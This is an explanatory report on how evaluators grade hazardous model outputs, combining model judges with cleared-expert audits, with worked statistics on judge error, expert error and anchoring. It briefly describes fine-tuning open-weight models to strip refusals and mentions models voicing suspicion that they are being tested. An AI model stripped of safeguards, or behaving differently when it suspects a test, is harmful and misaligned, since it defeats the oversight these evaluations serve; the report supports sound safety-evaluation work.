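# Combining model judges with expert spot checks to grade hazardous AI outputs

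## Why most answers are graded by a model and only some by experts

Developers and government institutes test language models for dangerous knowledge by asking them open-ended questions, for example on biology or chemistry, and grading the written answers against a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each grade. There are soon more answers than qualified people can read, so evaluators have another language model, called a model judge or autograder, do most of the grading. Subject experts grade a small share of the same answers. How much readers can trust the final score depends on how evaluators choose that share and how they use the experts' grades.

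### Where the answers come from

The need is greatest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and on their own servers they can also monitor use and step in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can disable all of these defences. Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In its *Updates on AISI's work* for October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reports that in a test on open-weight protein models, such filtering was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on new data).

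A test of the model as released therefore reveals little about what it can do after others modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the company's open-weight model gpt-oss long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat. A model judge graded the answers against detailed rubrics. The released version scored zero because it always refused. The team then trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and giving it a web browser and extra biology data. Its score rose past the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

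To test how well safeguards hold, an evaluator tries many attacks with different methods and settings. Each attack produces an attacked checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved after one attempt to remove its safeguards or restore its dangerous knowledge. The evaluator then has to run the whole set of questions on every checkpoint.

The grade has to rest on an answer's content, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still be wrong. Counting refusals would be easier, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes the caveat that compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In this section, a hazardous answer is one that an expert, applying the rubric, grades as giving correct and dangerous help. The evaluation aims to estimate the hazard rate, which is the share of a set of answers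 that is hazardous.

### How the UK institute grades long answers

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, September 2024) describes the procedure at the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Answers typically run from 100 to 400 words. For each question, experts write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the team usually revises the question and guidance together over two or three rounds. The model judge receives the question, the guidance and the answer, reasons step by step, and picks one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect, or no answer. The fourth grade is for answers that decline the question, whether on ethical grounds or for lack of knowledge. Separating these from wrong answers is important when studying a model that has just been trained to stop refusing.

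Under the institute's sample prompt, the judge must treat the guidance as exhaustive and use no outside information when marking an answer correct. This makes the judge's task closer to matching a text against a checklist than to judging the science. Most of the expertise comes from the people who wrote the guidance.

The team tunes the judge as it would any other model. Better prompts brought the largest gains. Grading the same answer several times and taking the most common grade helped less, and about five repeats were often enough. The team then compares the judge's grades with those of experts, who typically grade 50 answers per question set for each new AI system. It repeats this check when a system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar model family, because a judge that did well on a weaker model's answers may do badly on a stronger one's. On finished question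 sets, agreement between judge and experts usually fell between 0.75 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Experts do not grade every answer because there are too many to read. By the time of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had two private sets of open-ended questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. Each set had more than 280 questions, and the institute's default was to repeat every task ten times per model, which gives at least 2,800 answers per model on each set. At 100 to 400 words per answer, grading one model on one set would mean reading between 280,000 and 1.1 million words.

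The institute's newer studies grade longer answers, and more of them. In *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models for complete laboratory plans and expected good ones to exceed 3,000 tokens (word fragments). Their judge model scored each plan from 0 to 10 ten times, and they reported the median. A score of 5 or more counted as feasible. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues tested fourteen models, including two open-weight models that others had fine-tuned to remove their safety guardrails. They ran 20,088 configurations five times each, producing about 100,000 responses, and a judge model graded every response on two six-level scales. On the scale for ready-to-use criminal material, the judge gave four or higher to 5.6% of all responses and to 22.5% of those from the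 two altered models. Experts had helped write the rubrics and had scored the responses used to choose the judge, but no expert could have read the full set.

### What judges get wrong, and who can check them

Pencharz and colleagues list errors in both directions. The judge scores a plan too low if it uses a valid method that the rubric's writers did not foresee. It also occasionally credits a plan with information that is not in it, and it cannot check facts. In their case study, a harmless task on genetically modifying petunias, experts regraded a small subset of the plans that the judge had rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that subset. A common reason was that the rubric required a plan to name the specific vector (the DNA carrier) it uses, but the judge tended to accept a generic one.

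Random slips would partly cancel over thousands of answers. Systematic ones do not, and Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat them as the central worry about automated grading. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of that work, mentions studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, longer answers, and answers in a particular style or with certain keywords. An attack that happens to make a model more talkative could therefore raise its measured hazard with no change in what it knows. (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no sign of judges favouring their own outputs, so the bias may depend on the task.)

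Some evaluators respond by using several judges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a jury of three models for grading free-form biology answers and a separate judge for classifying refusals. Using a jury reduces the effect of any single judge's quirks but does not eliminate it, and in this case versions of all three jurors were also among the models being compared.

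Model judges' shortcomings become more pronounced in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where answers are long and rubrics have many steps, according to *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report's best judge did about as well as a small group of non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, yet the report still calls expert graders the gold standard and urges developers to validate a judge against domain experts before using it. An earlier RAND project, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), built a judge for laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

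Experts are usually expected to have a doctorate in the relevant subject. Wallace and colleagues required a PhD in a relevant biological discipline, such as virology or microbiology, and at least a year of laboratory work. Mai and colleagues, who studied fraud, turned to law enforcement and policy officials. Experts who grade hazardous material also need permission to see it. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it blanked out the worked examples even in the judge prompt it published. A cleared expert is a subject specialist who has permission to read and grade hazardous answers. Few people meet both conditions, so their time is scarce.

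### An invented example

As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose an evaluator attacks an open-weight model in 40 ways and asks each of the 40 attacked checkpoints 250 questions, which gives 10,000 answers. Of these, 500 are hazardous, though the evaluator does not know this. The model judge flags an answer when it grades it as hazardous. It flags 80% of the hazardous answers and 5% of the others. The budget covers 400 answers graded by cleared experts, or ten per checkpoint. At five minutes per answer, experts would need about 833 hours to grade all 10,000 answers and about 33 hours to grade 400.

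| | Truly hazardous | Truly not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge misses 100 hazardous answers and flags 475 that are not hazardous. These four cells determine every quantity that matters for designing expert checks.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | Share of all answers that is truly hazardous | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
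| Sensitivity | Share of truly hazardous answers that the judge flags | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of truly non-hazardous answers that the judge leaves unflagged | 9,025 / 9,500 = 95% |
| Share of flags that are right | Share of flagged answers that is truly hazardous | 400 / 875 = 46% |
| Hazard among the unflagged | Share of unflagged answers that is truly hazardous | 100 / 9,125 = 1.1% |
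| Raw judge rate | Share of all answers that the judge flags | 875 / 10,000 = 8.75% |

A judge with 95% specificity is wrong in more than half of its flags because hazardous answers are rare. There are 19 harmless answers for every hazardous one, so flagging 5% of the harmless answers produces more flags than flagging 80% of the hazardous ones.

The raw judge rate overstates the hazard by three quarters, and the size of the error changes with the hazard rate itself. Write *h* for the true hazard rate. The judge flags 80% of the hazardous share and 5% of the rest, so

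raw rate = 0.80*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*) = 0.05 + 0.75*h*.

With *h* at 5%, this gives the 8.75% in the table. If the attack failed completely and a checkpoint gave no hazardous answers, its raw rate would still average 5%, or 12 to 13 flags among its 250 answers. At a true rate of 20%, the two kinds of error cancel and the raw rate is correct. At a true rate of 50%, the raw rate is only 42.5%. The raw rate therefore overstates the success of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones. These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate on every checkpoint, but the UK institute rechecks its judge on new systems, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

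### Two uses for an expert's grade

An expert who reads an answer can correct the model judge's grade for it, either by removing the flag from a harmless answer or by identifying a hazardous one that the judge missed. The evaluator can also use expert grades to estimate how often the judge errs, including on the thousands of answers that no expert will read. One expert grade can serve both purposes, but a selection of answers that suits one purpose tends to suit the other poorly.

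In the example, if the evaluator spends all 400 expert gradings on answers picked at random from the 875 that the judge flagged, the experts will on average confirm 183 flags and overturn 217. But they will find none of the 100 hazardous answers that the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity will remain unknown. If the evaluator instead draws the 400 at random from all 10,000 answers, the experts will on average find 16 hazardous answers that the judge flagged, 4 that it missed, 19 false alarms and 361 harmless answers that it correctly left unflagged. They will correct only 23 grades but learn something about every cell of the table, although an estimate based on 4 missed answers would be imprecise.

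The UK institute usually collects fifty gradings per question set for a new system. That can be enough to estimate agreement reasonably well when correct and incorrect answers are both common. But if only 5% of answers are hazardous, fifty randomly drawn answers would include about two or three hazardous ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

Evaluators have three main ways of choosing which answers go to experts. They can send only flagged answers, as Pencharz and colleagues did when they drew five plans per task from those their judge had rated feasible. They can draw an audit sample, picking answers at random with known probabilities of selection. Or they can use escalation, sending experts the answers on which several judges disagree or a single judge's score is close to the cutoff.

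## How far the expert's grade can serve as the truth

However evaluators choose answers for expert review, they count every difference between the judge's grade and the expert's as the judge's error. This is fair only if the expert is right. An answer counts as hazardous when an expert grades it so, but two qualified experts can apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree. It is more useful to think of the truth as the grade competent experts would settle on given enough time, and of one expert's five-minute grade as a measurement of it.

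Medical studies give some idea of how much experts agree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used model judges on clinical text. Judges agreed closely with physicians on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93) and much less on complex reasoning, where physicians agreed with each other hardly more than they did with the judges. In MedHELM, one of the larger projects, the correlation was 0.47 between a jury of models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. When a judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert would, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the judge, rather than the expert, is wrong.

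### How one large study handled disagreement

Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran one of the largest expert-grading efforts in this field. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a pre-release model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks better than an internet search did. The 527 participants wrote attack plans, some with the model's help and some without. Forty-six technical and 32 operational experts graded the plans. To qualify as a technical expert, a person needed a completed or advanced PhD in the relevant field, specific expertise in CBRN weapons or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor. Operational experts qualified through research on terrorism or organised crime, or through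 long experience of either in military, intelligence or police work. (The paper's total is 67 people, presumably because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same.)

Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan independently, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or at least 30 percentage points apart on an estimated likelihood, another expert also graded the plan. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings. The team called the additional expert an adjudicator, but this person could not overrule the others, because the team averaged the new rating with theirs. If two experts score a plan's accuracy at 2 and 8 and the adjudicator also chooses 8, the plan gets a 6, which none of them gave. Graders who must choose between "hazardous" and "not hazardous" cannot average their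 grades this way and need another rule, such as a majority vote.

The trigger also misses some large disagreements. One expert could put the chance of success at 2% and another at 20%, a tenfold difference, without triggering adjudication. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the rule applied.

The two panels sometimes disagreed as groups. On average, technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. The team had set a threshold of 4% based on past plots and compared it with the lower average, so the biological plans stayed below it. The midpoint of the two averages, about 11%, would have been above it. These were forecasts about plans that nobody could carry out, and experts should agree more on the narrower task of checking an answer against a rubric. Still, an evaluator needs to fix the rule for combining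 expert grades before seeing the grades, because the rule can determine the result.

### What expert errors do to the judge's measured accuracy

In the invented example, 500 of the 10,000 answers are hazardous and the judge flags 80% of those 500. Suppose experts grade every answer, miss 10% of the hazardous ones and wrongly mark 1% of the others as hazardous. Suppose also that their errors are independent of the judge's, so among hazardous answers, and likewise among harmless ones, the judge flags the same share whether or not the expert grades them correctly.

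| | Marked hazardous by the expert | Of these, flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hazardous | 450 | 360 |
| Truly not hazardous | 95 | 5 |
| Total | 545 | 365 |

The judge appears to catch 67% of hazardous answers (365 of the 545 that experts marked hazardous), although its true sensitivity is 80%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the experts' 1% error rate on harmless answers. They wrongly mark 95 harmless answers as hazardous, and when the judge correctly leaves about 90 of them unflagged, the comparison counts each one as a miss. The experts' misses alone would leave the figure at 80%, because the judge flags the same share of the 450 hazardous answers they catch as of all 500. The judge's apparent specificity falls only from 95% to 94.6%.

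Write *a* for the share of hazardous answers that experts recognise, *b* for the share of harmless answers that they wrongly mark, and *h* for the true hazard rate. Then

apparent sensitivity = [0.80*ah* + 0.05*b*(1 − *h*)] / [*ah* + *b*(1 − *h*)].

With *a* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.01, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 41% when 1% of answers are hazardous, 67% at 5%, 77% at 20% and 79% at 50%. The same judge therefore looks much worse on checkpoints where the attack failed than on those where it succeeded, and an evaluator could mistake this for a real change in the judge.

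It is a strong assumption that the experts and the judge err independently, because they work from the same rubric. If the rubric leaves out a valid method, both may mark down an answer that uses it. In the extreme case, all 50 hazardous answers that the experts miss are among the judge's 100 misses, and all 95 that they wrongly mark as hazardous are among its 475 false alarms. The judge then appears to catch 495 of 545, or 91%. With the same error rates, a judge with 80% sensitivity can therefore appear to have 67% or 91%, depending only on whether it and the experts err on the same answers. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem between the judge and the model under test. If both lack the same knowledge, standard agreement measures cannot distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance.

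High agreement between experts does not rule this out. Two experts with the error rates above, erring independently, would give the same grade to 97% of answers, mostly because almost all answers are plainly harmless. But when one expert marked an answer as hazardous, the other would agree only 74% of the time. Evaluators should also report how often experts agree when one marks an answer as hazardous.

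An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can easily correct the measured hazard rate. If experts flag 90% of hazardous answers and 1% of safe ones, the share they flag is *r* = 0.90*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*), where *h* is the true hazard rate. Then *h* = (*r* − 0.01) / 0.89, so an observed 5.45% corrects to 5%. Estimating those error rates requires a better reference than a single expert, such as several experts who grade a subset separately and then discuss it.

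### Experts who see the judge's verdict

Because expert grading was expensive, Gupta and colleagues suggest having AI systems assign preliminary scores and experts validate them. They add that this scheme would need careful calibration against fully human grading to avoid systematic bias. One source of bias is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Some teams already check their judges by showing experts the judges' scores. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that help people detect anomalies, five experts saw the judge's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and marked whether they agreed. The team recognised that blind scoring limits anchoring best but considered it too laborious, since each answer needed five related scores. As a safeguard, it chose experts who had not worked on the questions, but this does not stop the judge's score from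 anchoring them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one author read every judge's score and justification while rating 65 transcripts for how openly the model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test. The team then compared the judges with these ratings.

Controlled experiments suggest that a model judge scores too high when it is compared with graders who have seen its verdicts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. Some groups worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main test, on health and vaccine decisions in New York, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's suggestions were scored on F1, which combines how many of the model's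 labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. They scored 0.47 against the unaided groups' labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen them. The suggestions also changed how common things appeared to be, with one label, for people who based their decisions on data, going from 4 excerpts to 19. People who had seen the suggestions also agreed more with each other, so agreement among graders who have all seen the same verdict is poor evidence that they are right.

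Those were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and specialists may be less swayed by a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interview transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels on screen. Agreement with the model rose for all four, and the average Cohen's kappa (which discounts agreement by chance) went from 0.44 to 0.72. One expert went from 0.29 to 0.84 and another only from 0.60 to 0.62. The sample is tiny, though, and each comparison involves two different transcripts.

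Radiology offers a cleaner test, because researchers can plant wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, since the system was simulated. But the judge in the invented example is right on 94% of all answers, so experts auditing a random sample would have good reason to trust it and could easily stop looking for its mistakes.

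Other results are more reassuring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it, while very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong labels. Expertise seems to protect graders somewhat from a model's mistakes, but the evidence is too mixed for an evaluator to assume that cleared experts are unaffected.

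Even moderate anchoring would distort an audit. Suppose the experts in the example would grade every answer correctly without seeing the judge's verdict, but accept half of its errors when they do see it. They would accept 50 of its 100 misses and about 238 of its 475 false alarms. The judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 93%, and the hazard rate calculated from the experts' grades would be 6.9%, when the true rate is 5%.

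### Blind grading, shown verdicts and late reveals

Evaluators can hide the model judge's verdict from the expert throughout, show it from the start, or show it only after the expert has recorded a grade. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the last two options. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's findings and could revise it.

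When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The gap almost vanished for findings that need immediate care (67% and 65%). Those findings may be the closest parallel to a hazardous answer, but the researchers added that comparison after seeing the results. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. Seeing the AI's findings at once made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The reference used to measure accuracy was also imperfect, since it was a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists whose kappa on these deliberately difficult images was only 0.44.

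The radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so asking for a provisional diagnosis added no measurable time.

The evidence on whether a visible verdict saves time is contradictory. In Choi and colleagues' study, policy experts worked through 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, crowdworkers took 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The table applies these ratios to the example's 400 expert gradings, at five minutes each.

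| Way of grading | Expert time for 400 answers | What the grades are good for |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 33 hours | Estimating the judge's error rates and the hazard rate |
| Verdict shown | 14 hours at the policy experts' ratio, 41 to 56 at the crowdworkers' | Correcting single grades, with a pull towards the judge |
| Blind, then reveal | 33 hours plus second looks | Estimation from the first grade, correction from the second |

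Second looks take little time if experts reconsider only the answers on which they and the judge differ. With the expert error rates assumed above, that would be about 28 of the 400 answers, or a little over two hours at the full five minutes each. The evaluator should keep both the original and revised grades, and use the originals to estimate the judge's accuracy. Revised grades tend to move towards the judge's, and nobody reconsiders the answers to which the expert and judge gave the same wrong grade.

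Even when the screen hides the judge's verdict, an expert who knows that every answer in the queue was flagged knows what the judge decided. Mixing in unflagged answers solves this, and hiding which checkpoint produced an answer prevents similar guesses about whether the attack worked.

### When to ask a second expert

Grading a new answer improves the estimate of an average more than grading an old answer again. If experts in the example grade 400 random answers once, the standard error of the share they mark as hazardous is about 1.1 percentage points. If they grade 200 answers twice, it is about 1.5 points. A second grade reduces only the noise in the expert's grading, while a new answer also reduces sampling noise.

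But grading more answers does not reduce the systematic effect of the experts' errors on the comparison. The judge's apparent sensitivity would settle at 67% however many answers the experts graded, if they graded each only once. A second expert can remove most of this error by regrading a few answers, preferably those that the first expert marked as hazardous, because 17% of these grades are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the "not hazardous" grades. Alternatively, a second expert can decide the cases in which the first expert and the judge disagree. The table gives long-run averages for both schemes and assumes that the second expert is as fallible as the first, grades blind and errs independently.

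| Scheme | Extra gradings per 400 answers | Judge's apparent sensitivity | Apparent hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per answer | 0 | 67% | 5.5% |
| Second expert regrades each answer marked hazardous, and the mark stands only if both agree | 22 | 80% | 4.1% |
| Second expert decides wherever first expert and judge differ | 28 | 83% | 4.9% |
| True values | | 80% | 5% |

Counting an answer as hazardous only when two experts agree corrects the estimate of the judge's sensitivity but underestimates the hazard rate, since both experts must recognise the hazard. If a second expert instead settles disagreements between the first expert and the judge, the estimated hazard rate is nearly right, but the judge looks slightly too good because errors it shares with the first expert stay hidden. If such shared errors are common, the evaluator should also have a second expert regrade a random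 sample of the answers on which the first expert and the judge agreed.

A second opinion is also worthwhile when one grade could decide a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator counts an attack as successful if an expert finds any hazardous answer among ten from its checkpoint. With a 1% error rate, the expert has a 9.6% chance of wrongly marking at least one answer even if none are hazardous. Over 40 failed attacks, that would create about four false successes. Requiring a second expert to confirm each mark lowers the chance to about 0.1% per checkpoint and adds an average of one grading for every ten failed attacks.

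## Measuring how well the judge agrees with experts

Evaluators can compare a model judge's grades with expert grades using several measures, and the choice of measure matters a great deal when hazardous answers are rare. Some common measures then give a high score to a judge that never flags an answer as hazardous, and some change with the share of hazardous answers even when the judge grades the same way. All of them treat the expert's grade as correct, so the experts' errors carry over into the results.

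### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which the judge and the expert give the same grade. In the invented example, they agree on 400 hazardous answers and 9,025 harmless ones, or 94.25% of the 10,000. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher, at 95%, because it would agree with the experts on all 9,500 harmless answers. An evaluator who chose between the two by percentage agreement would therefore pick the judge that misses every hazardous answer.

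Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The example's judge flags 875 answers. If it flagged that many at random, about 44 of the flags would fall on hazardous answers and about 8,669 harmless answers would stay unflagged, so it would agree with the experts 87.1% of the time. The judge's actual agreement is 7.1 percentage points higher, out of a possible 12.9, which gives it a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0 for a judge that never flags an answer.

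Kappa still counts a missed hazard and a false alarm as the same kind of mistake. Suppose another judge misses 300 of the 500 hazardous answers and raises no false alarms. Its kappa is 0.56, almost the same as that of the example's judge, which misses only 100. That difference matters a lot to an evaluator who wants to know whether an attack has restored dangerous knowledge.

Kappa also depends on how common hazardous answers are. If half of all answers were hazardous, and the example's judge still flagged 80% of hazardous answers and 5% of the others, it would agree with the experts on 87.5% of answers. Chance would account for 50%, so kappa would be 0.75. Although agreement would be lower than before, kappa would rise from "moderate" to "substantial" by the labels that researchers often attach to it.

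Krippendorff's alpha, which the UK AI Security Institute uses to check its judges, gives the same two values in this example, 0.55 and 0.75. The institute's usual range of 0.75 to 0.90 therefore depends on the mix of grades in its question sets, and the same judges could score lower on answers that are nearly all harmless.

Kappa falls when hazards are rare, and this is appropriate because a single flag is then less trustworthy. Kappa fairly describes how a judge did on one set of answers, but it isn't a fixed property of the judge.

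### Which figures carry over to new answers

Sensitivity is calculated only from hazardous answers and specificity only from harmless ones, so neither changes merely because the share of hazardous answers does. Evaluators need both, since a judge can get perfect sensitivity by flagging everything or perfect specificity by flagging nothing. The table shows the example's judge at four hazard rates, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 95%.

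| Hazard rate | Agreement | Agreement of a judge that never flags | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.85% | 99% | 0.22 | 14% |
| 5% | 94.25% | 95% | 0.55 | 46% |
| 20% | 92% | 80% | 0.75 | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.75 | 94% |

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work out every other column for any hazard rate. For kappa, the formula is

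kappa = 2*h*(1 − *h*)(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / [*h*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *h*)],

where *h* is the hazard rate and *q* is the share of answers that the judge flags. The calculation does not work in reverse. As the judge with 300 misses shows, a kappa of about 0.55 fits very different pairs of sensitivity and specificity, so a reader who has only the kappa cannot tell how many hazards the judge misses.

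Evaluators have some freedom in choosing answers for a validation. A random sample of 400 answers from the example contains only about 20 hazardous ones, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity would run from about 58% to 92%. A set of 400 answers, half of them hazardous, would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. The evaluator could apply the sensitivity and specificity from that set to the real answers, but not the kappa of 0.75 or the 94% share of flags that were correct.

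Experts could write the extra hazardous answers, or a more capable model could produce them, but these answers may be easier or harder to grade than the ones the evaluator cares about. Choosing them from answers the judge flagged would make its sensitivity look perfect, because the set would contain only hazards it had caught.

That last problem limits how well sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new checkpoint. Both are averages over different kinds of answers, and the new checkpoint can produce a different mix. Suppose two thirds of the hazardous answers in the example are complete and textbook-like, and the judge flags 95% of them. The remaining third are dangerous because of a detail the rubric barely covers, and the judge flags half of those. Its overall sensitivity is then 80%. On a checkpoint where the proportions are reversed, the same judge would have a sensitivity of 65%.

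Refusals cause a similar problem for specificity, especially in tests of attacked models. Suppose half of the 9,500 harmless answers are refusals, which the judge never flags. All 475 false alarms then come from the 4,750 attempts to help that were wrong, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Now suppose two checkpoints have no dangerous knowledge. One still refuses everything and gets no flags. The other no longer refuses after the attack, so it gives 250 wrong answers and gets about 25 flags. An evaluator who corrected that 10% raw rate with the overall sensitivity and specificity would conclude that 6.7% of the second checkpoint's answers were hazardous, when none are.

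Evaluators can avoid this by reporting specificity separately for refusals and for attempted answers. The UK institute's separate grade for "no answer" makes that easy. It also helps to measure the judge separately on any other kind of answer that an attack might make more or less common.

### Errors on graded scales

When a rubric awards points, evaluators often use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. Dividing it by the length of the scale gives a normalised error between 0 and 1, which can be compared across scales. For example, an average error of 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 gives a normalised error of 0.1.

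With only two grades, scored 0 and 1, the mean absolute error is the share of outputs on which the judge and the experts disagree. It is 0.0575 for the example's judge and 0.05 for one that never flags, so, like percentage agreement, it favors the judge that never flags. On longer scales, a judge can also get a low error by always giving the most typical score. Evaluators should therefore compare a judge's error with the lowest error that a constant score can achieve.

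The mean absolute error also does not show whether a judge tends to score too high or too low. A judge that scores every answer one point too high has the same error as one that scores half of them one point too high and the rest one point too low, but only the first raises the average score, by one point. With the cut-off of 5 out of 10 that Pencharz and colleagues used, giving 5 to a plan worth 4 is a one-point error that changes the verdict, while giving 10 to a plan worth 6 is a four-point error that does not. When a conclusion depends on a cut-off, evaluators also need the judge's sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off.

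### How judges have done on hazard-related answers

Dev and colleagues at RAND used normalised mean absolute error to test five judges, all OpenAI or Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025, on three sets of answers related to hazards. (A fourth set consisted of school essays.)

BioTAQ is the set closest to an evaluation of dangerous knowledge. It has 48 answers on designing and making bacteria that secrete superantigens, which are toxins that overstimulate the immune system. Each rubric lists 1 to 22 items worth one point each, and three biologists with doctoral-level expertise graded every answer. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old open-weight model.

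HarmBench has 596 answers from 24 models to harmful requests, such as those about cybercrime or harassment. Three people judged whether the model complied with each request, and the RAND team summed their marks into a score from 0 to 3. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. One of three biologists scored each log from 0 to 6.

The team compared five ways of setting up a judge. Each table cell gives the error of GPT-4.1, the judge that did best with the simplest method, followed by the range across all five judges.

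| Method | BioTAQ | HarmBench | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.120 (0.120–0.263) | 0.098 (0.098–0.146) | 0.038 (0.038–0.105) |
| One call for each item on the rubric's list | 0.144 (0.136–0.155) | not tested | 0.086 (0.076–0.131) |
| Rubric split into weighted sub-criteria | not tested | 0.235 (0.196–0.387) | not tested |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.129 (0.129–0.258) | 0.436 (0.436–0.524) | 0.133 (0.045–0.214) |
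| Prompt tuned automatically on synthetic answers | 0.122 (0.122–0.283) | 0.469 (0.116–0.469) | 0.188 (0.188–0.198) |

Giving the judge the whole rubric in one prompt usually worked best. Dev and colleagues suspect that automatic tuning did badly because it fitted the judge to synthetic answers unlike the real ones. On BioTAQ, grading one item at a time gave the most consistent results across judges. It cut the error of the weakest judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155, so it may be a good choice for evaluators who must use a small model. The differences for GPT-4.1 on BioTAQ are too small to interpret, because with 48 answers the 95% interval for its best result runs from 0.086 to 0.163.

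An error of 0.12 means that on a ten-item rubric the judge is 1.2 points away from the experts' average. Part of that error comes from disagreement among the experts. If two of three experts award a point for an item, their average is two thirds of a point, and a judge that can only give 0 or 1 will be off by at least a third of a point.

With automatic tuning, four of the five judges had exactly the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, and identical test statistics, most likely because all four gave every log the same score. If so, a judge could get an error of about 0.188 on this set without reading the logs, and the 0.038 that GPT-4.1 reached with the plain rubric is a real improvement. BioTAQ has no such reference point, though one would be most useful there. A weak model probably misses many of the items on a rubric, so a judge that awarded few points every time might do quite well.

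None of the three sets shows how well a judge would grade fluent, mostly correct answers from a strong model after an attack has removed its safeguards. HarmBench comes closest, because many of its answers came from attempts to get around safeguards. But its graders assessed whether a model complied, which is easier to judge than whether its biology is right. Newer judges may well make fewer errors on the same 48 BioTAQ answers, but they will also have to grade answers from newer models, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

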